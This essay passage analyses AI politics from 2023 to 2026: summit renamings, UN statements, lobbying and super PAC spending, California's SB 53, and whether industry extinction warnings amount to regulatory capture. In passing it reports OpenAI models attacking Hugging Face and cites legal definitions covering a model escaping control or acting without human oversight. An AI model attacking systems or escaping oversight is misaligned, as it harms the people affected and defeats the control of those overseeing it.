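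Congress did not pass the licensing law, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. This is close to the harm Harris had described in London, and Congress did not have to settle the argument about extinction to legislate against it.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

Governments' attention to AI safety in 2023 did not last in the same form, as the names of the summits suggest. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley led to an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes Bletchley as unique in taking seriously the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities,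 not its safety.

Days later Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, which he could do without Congress because Biden had issued it without Congress.

Elections had changed the politics and governments were short of money, but nobody had shown in the meantime that the risks were smaller. In Britain, the government's emphasis changed much more than its advisers did. The cabinet agreed its commitment to AI in November 2024, after two months of spending reviews and budget cuts, according to the New Statesman. The guest speaker at that meeting was Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on the existential threat the year before. Matt Clifford, who had helped to set up the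 safety institute, later wrote the government's plan for AI opportunities, published in January 2025. A guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast hosted by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, called him the "go to guy" for both governments.

The new names also make the work seem to have changed more than it did. British ministers said their institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It would no longer cover bias, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, complained about this. In 2023 Sunak had promised that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. So dropping the word "safety" hurt AI ethics researchers at least as much as it hurt safety advocates. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously worked at OpenAI, helped to found a research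 group on governing advanced AI, and also advises the prime minister, according to her GovAI profile.

The idea of an IPCC for AI survived too. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, according to a lead author quoted in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Staff, budgets and annual reports keep an issue on the policy agenda after ministers stop making speeches about it. If the letters helped to create any of these, that may be their most lasting effect on governments.

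### Appeals and answers in 2026

By mid-September 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies had asked Washington for tools to pace AI, and the heads of those companies had called for AI to be paced. The appeals had clearly reached the top of the administration. TechRadar reported Vance's response in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. It also noted that none of the company heads had named a model that would be delayed because of the new caution.

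A week later AI was a leading subject at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives a day-by-day account for the Future of Life Institute:

- On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that declared that day that people must keep control of AI.
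- On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
- On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

"Pacing" was not a usual term in AI diplomacy when Guterres used it, eight weeks after the employees had put it in a title and within weeks of Amodei's essay. The timing suggests that he picked up the word from these public statements, but it doesn't establish that they caused the diplomatic concern. The panel's warning also followed the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed diplomats even if no employee had signed anything.

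Aguirre welcomed the declarations as a "groundswell" but wanted countries to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He runs an organisation that campaigns for these measures, so he had reason to stress the momentum and to call it insufficient. He was right that it was insufficient, because declarations don't bind companies.

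Trump's position was at first close to a refusal of what the employees had asked for. But after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). His administration had also shown that it could act against a developer by forcing Anthropic to withdraw a model for a few weeks. That happened before the employees published their statement, so it can't have been a response to them.

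On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His call is closer to what the 22 countries said in September than to the employees' request for pacing.

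The committee does change what the government works on, since ministers and officials will have to prepare for its meetings. The government's approach to legislation has changed less. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a bill devoted to AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Sunak had also put international principles before legislation three years earlier.

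## Who gains when long-term risk gets the attention?

Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that political leaders had to take the extinction warning seriously because leading AI developers had signed it. Many critics saw the same signatures as a reason for suspicion. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in the science magazine Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork".

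This suspicion usually conflates three questions: whether AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction, whether they give the warnings in order to benefit, and whether the warnings are true.

### Benefit, motive and truth

A roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak and offers to replace it for $10,000. He benefits if she believes him, but he may still be sincere, and the roof may still be rotten. His interest only affects how much his word is worth. Suppose that a fifth of the roofs in the street are failing, and that he warns the owner of every failing roof but also half the owners of sound ones. The chance that a roof he warns about is really failing is

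0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

So his warning raises the chance from 20 to 33 per cent. If he warned everybody, it would stay at 20 per cent. Either way, his interest in selling a roof doesn't make the existing one any safer. The homeowner can ask a surveyor who doesn't sell roofs. Similarly, people worried about AI can look at the incidents of 2026, or listen to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't speak for companies that sell AI.

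Critics often take a more generous view of the motives behind these warnings than their headlines suggest. Calo thinks most of the people who signed the extinction statement are sincerely concerned. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch doubts that executives planned the warnings at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and promoted it. A company can do this without anyone lying, by giving a platform to employees whose honest opinions suit it.

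### What a company could gain

Warnings that AI could end the human race can also advertise AI products, because a technology that powerful could presumably handle ordinary work such as running a call centre. Calo suspects that businesses and teachers who hear the warnings will mostly fear being left behind. The New Republic complained in 2026 that Dario Amodei was again warning that AI could "threaten humanity itself" while his company, Anthropic, neared a valuation of $1 trillion.

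A warning about a model can also advertise it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that its Claude Mythos Preview model had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An official may read that as a threat to hospitals, and a bank's head of security may read it as a reason to buy. But the claim appeals to buyers because it is specific. A general warning about extinction does little to persuade a customer who can try the model on her own work. Anthropic's valuation rose while its products were improving, so the rise doesn't show that fear attracted investors.

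Warnings could also draw attention away from harms that a company might have to pay for. Calo argued that a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing bias or compensating people who lose their jobs. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. That prediction was reasonable in 2023 but now looks wrong. By September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

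*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives, by contrast, talk about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules.

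Kayser-Bril is right that official language changed, but his account of the companies' strategy has several problems. He treats the pause letter as part of that strategy, although a non-profit wrote it and the leading companies rejected its request. In Brussels, extra legal duties for the most powerful models followed talk of extreme risk, which doesn't fit the claim that companies used such talk to escape the AI Act. Companies also fought those duties. Experts interviewed for a study of industry influence described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that it covered fewer systems.

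The contrast with tobacco is also overstated, because people with ties to AI companies do ask for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a well-known article calling for policy based on science and evidence. It reports that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in many industries argue for self-regulation, so AI executives might do so even without talk of extinction.

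Finally, a company that warns of danger may gain a reputation for safety, which can help it with regulators and customers. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use privacy tools, fairness measures and alignment techniques to influence the law. A company that already has such a technique can argue that officials should rely on the technique instead of writing a rule.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index shows that some of these reputations have little basis. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The seven reviewers found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that the reviewers included prominent people who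 already shared the institute's worries.

A company that only wanted the reputation might well make a promise and drop it once keeping it hurt its business. But so might a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would let someone worse take the lead, which is how Anthropic explained its own change. A company's response to legislation helps distinguish the two, because one that would stop if its rivals stopped too should welcome a law that binds them all.

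### What regulatory capture would predict

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, as saying that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In Stigler's classic version of the theory, big companies support strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. If obeying a rule cost any AI developer $5 million a year, for example, it would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company that takes in $10 billion and half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million.

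Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. For the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors. Agenda-setting was the channel of industry influence they named most often, coming up in 15 of the interviews. But most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

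Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't qualify. Capture is hard to prove under this definition because people disagree about what the public interest is. Their interviewees gave 14 different goals for regulating AI.

Three simple accounts of the companies' motives lead to different predictions:

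- If large companies want to keep rivals out, they should support strict rules and oppose exemptions for small firms.
- If they want a free hand, they should fight strict rules, weaken the ones they can't stop, and prefer voluntary standards.
- If they want the protection they ask for in public, they should support binding rules even when these cost them money.

### How the companies lobbied

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta campaigned against it while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation, according to Pluribus News. After lawmakers amended the bill in response to industry feedback, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk gave it mild support. If the biggest companies had been using fear of catastrophe to obtain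 strict rules, they would have had reason to support the bill.

The following year's bill, SB 53, was much narrower. It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million.

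This looks like companies weakening a rule rather than using it to keep out smaller rivals. With the revenue threshold at $500 million, the hypothetical $5 million rule would cost the smallest company it fully covers 1 per cent of its revenue. Companies trying to burden small rivals would have wanted a lower threshold.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade associations opposed it or demanded amendments. Accounts conflict on OpenAI and Meta, with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relaying a report that neither opposed the bill publicly and GovTech calling them among its largest and most vocal opponents. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". IAPP also reports that Anthropic said the law would set standards it already followed. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting the law,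 and competitors with weaker practices would have more to change. This fits the self-interest argument, but the evidence would look the same for a company that had adopted good practices early.

Alex Bores, a New York politician, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in 2026, the industry fought over his candidacy. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

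The companies and their allies have been most persistent about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the campaign:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.
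- In July 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.
- In November 2026 one of them, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would let stricter state laws survive.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The case for one set of rules is reasonable, since a developer can't easily run a different model in each state. But Leading the Future wants a light national law, and a company that mainly wanted consistency could accept a strict one.

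Public First Action, the advocacy group behind the Public First network, opposes preemption unless a strong federal standard replaces the state laws, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden many state laws, so whether Anthropic kept to that position depends on whether the draft's federal standard was strong enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, as described earlier, was not convinced that it was.

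Most of the industry has acted as though it wanted to avoid regulation. Stigler's version fits badly, except perhaps for Anthropic, which supports rules that it can follow more easily than others can.

### Karpf's case against Amodei's plan

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the best case for suspecting Anthropic in particular. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, wrote it in response to Amodei's September essay on pacing. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a set of rules for all AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all three proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

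Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the AI race, and a leader can gain from a collective slowdown because its lead lasts longer. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposals, and competitors who are behind don't usually welcome a plan that would keep them behind. Their approval committed them to little, since neither had agreed to delay a particular model.

Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose huge fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its staff, he argued, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared the arrangement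 to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In July, Anthropic had called for governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and have some way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These measures would apply to Anthropic too. Karpf's objection holds only insofar as Anthropic would help to design the tests.

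Open-weight developers have a particular reason to worry about those tests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's plan to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. A test could shut out open-weight models without mentioning them, for example by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. Whether such a requirement would be capture depends on whether open release of a very capable model is dangerous, which can't be judged from Anthropic's profits.

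Anthropic's defenders argue that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it is better for developers who care about safety to lead. Lawfare is sympathetic to this argument but advises policymakers to keep some "healthy skepticism" because Amodei has so much money at stake. That seems about right, because the argument is coherent but can justify almost any commercial decision.

### Where the money went

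Much of the political money goes to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the midterms. The table gives some other totals, taken from Stan's election report, Anthropic's own announcement, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and three reports on lobbying: Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

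| Who | Purpose | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Federal lobbying | about $6.5 million | January–June 2026 | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | $3.53 million | January–June 2026 | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | $2.22 million | January–June 2026 | Digi.no |
| Meta | Federal lobbying | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | Federal lobbying | about $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | POGO |
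| Leading the Future | Funds at launch | about $100 million | August 2025 | Stan |
| Public First Action | Funds raised | over $80 million | By 30 June 2026 | Axios |
| Anthropic | Gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Anthropic |
| All AI super PACs | House and Senate races | $79 million | 2026 elections | Stan |

Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the extinction statement, lobbied more than any other technology giant last summer, so heavy lobbying doesn't depend on frightening people. The industry's donors also disagree about what they want. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest donors. But Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's network.

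Altman signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI's president funds a campaign against the sort of rules that might follow from it. If executives were warning about extinction as a joint strategy to win regulation that protects their companies, they would be expected to fund the same side.

Anthropic said its $40 million gift would pay for public education and policy work and could not benefit candidates' campaigns. The restriction has a limited effect, because a group that gets its education budget from one donor can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic was unusually open about agenda-setting, describing the gift as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

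The donors' spending achieved less than they hoped. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that a few days before the election, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general election races. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

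### What warnings have cost

A company that warns about AI risk only for its own benefit would presumably stop once the warnings began to hurt it. Executives' warnings have already led directly to legal and political trouble for some companies. According to Claims Journal, the coalition of non-profits that sued five AI companies in November cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. President Trump attacked Anthropic after its chief executive called for a slowdown.

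Other setbacks for the companies are less clearly connected to their warnings. POGO mentions subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law, but the agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, so the incidents may have mattered more than the warnings. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model for a few weeks in the summer, the company's statements about the dangers of its models may have encouraged officials to act, or officials may have based the decision on what the model could do.

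The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic doesn't belong on the list. The department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a conflict over military uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons, rather than over public warnings.

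Even a real cost doesn't prove that someone is sincere, because the benefits may be larger. Anthropic's share sale still broke records afterward. But the costs make it harder to believe that the warnings are an easy way to make money.

### The same test for everyone else

AI safety groups gain donations, jobs and influence when people fear catastrophe. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in ten days in June 2026, and attributed this to anger at super PACs that were attacking supporters of regulation. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, points out that special interests outside the regulated industry can also capture policy. Funding from Anthropic gives a safety group an obvious reason to soften its criticism of the company. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, and the Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement against it.

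Safety groups also sometimes exaggerate how badly funded they are. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the Bores race, the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

AI ethics organisations gain when present harms get the attention. AlgorithmWatch, for example, would probably get more work if laws required the kind of rights assessments it develops. The sums are far smaller, though. The Ford Foundation's two-year grant to DAIR in 2023 was about an eighteenth of the $20 million Anthropic donated in July 2026. But a small grant can matter more to an institute with a few employees than the larger sum does to Anthropic, so the size of a gift is a poor measure of how much it might influence someone.

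Open-weight companies benefit if people dismiss the danger or see concentrated power as a bigger one. The French company Mistral, which received a failing grade in the safety index, told Axios that the method penalised open models and that it was risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what was safe. This argument is serious, but it also serves Mistral's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, especially those from companies and investors that would profit from fewer rules. Their examples include statements by Andreessen and the head of Hugging Face.

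Accelerationist investors have perhaps the simplest interest, since the companies they own can grow faster if the danger is imaginary. Someone who rejects Amodei's warnings because he profits from AI should, to be consistent, reject Andreessen's reassurance for the same reason, and neither rejection shows whether the danger is real.

Politicians gain donors, enemies and power, and their positions can change quickly. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes federal officials pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken AI safety bills. Soon afterwards, the administration was considering government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump officials had mocked. New evidence about the models may have changed their minds, but both positions also kept decisions about AI in Washington, where the president could make them.

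### Who loses

The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's spending drowns out ordinary people. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. But these opponents, who can vote where the data centres would be built, have done well without famous signatories. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

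People whose problems are scattered have a harder time being heard. A content moderator in Kenya can't vote in California, and someone wrongly arrested by police may never meet another person in the same position. Individuals can comment on proposed federal rules, but their comments seldom resemble the ones officials find most useful. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal documents about AI. It excluded 10,452 very short attachments, about four-fifths of which came from individuals.

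Tran and colleagues found that, among the comments they kept, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups after adjusting for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments. The finding doesn't cover private meetings or what officials did with the comments. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

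A law about catastrophe can also leave out most of the people AI harms. SB 53 requires plans for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Developers must report some smaller incidents too, such as when they lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured as a result. The man who died after a chatbot mistook his chest pain for indigestion would not count under either rule, nor would a thousand separate deaths like his. His family could still sue, as they could have without SB 53, but the law gives them no additional help.

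While bargaining over SB 53, lawmakers dropped protection for contractors who report dangers, and the final version covers only certain employees. Affected groups were still involved. Unions supported the bill, which gives them three of the fourteen seats on a body planning a public computing centre. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that workers need an equal voice in AI policy because large AI companies already have so much influence over it.

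Other harms have no obvious group to complain about them. *Brainrot* argues that people who lose skills by relying on AI, or become addicted to it, get too little attention because companies and technical researchers largely set AI safety priorities. People who gradually lose a skill such as writing may not notice, and are unlikely to campaign about it.

The largest threat to these people in recent years came from the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected, not from talk of extinction. It would have blocked state laws on discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots as well as on catastrophic risk. Its supporters mostly wanted lighter regulation, and Anthropic opposed it, even though the company has an interest in warning about the future.
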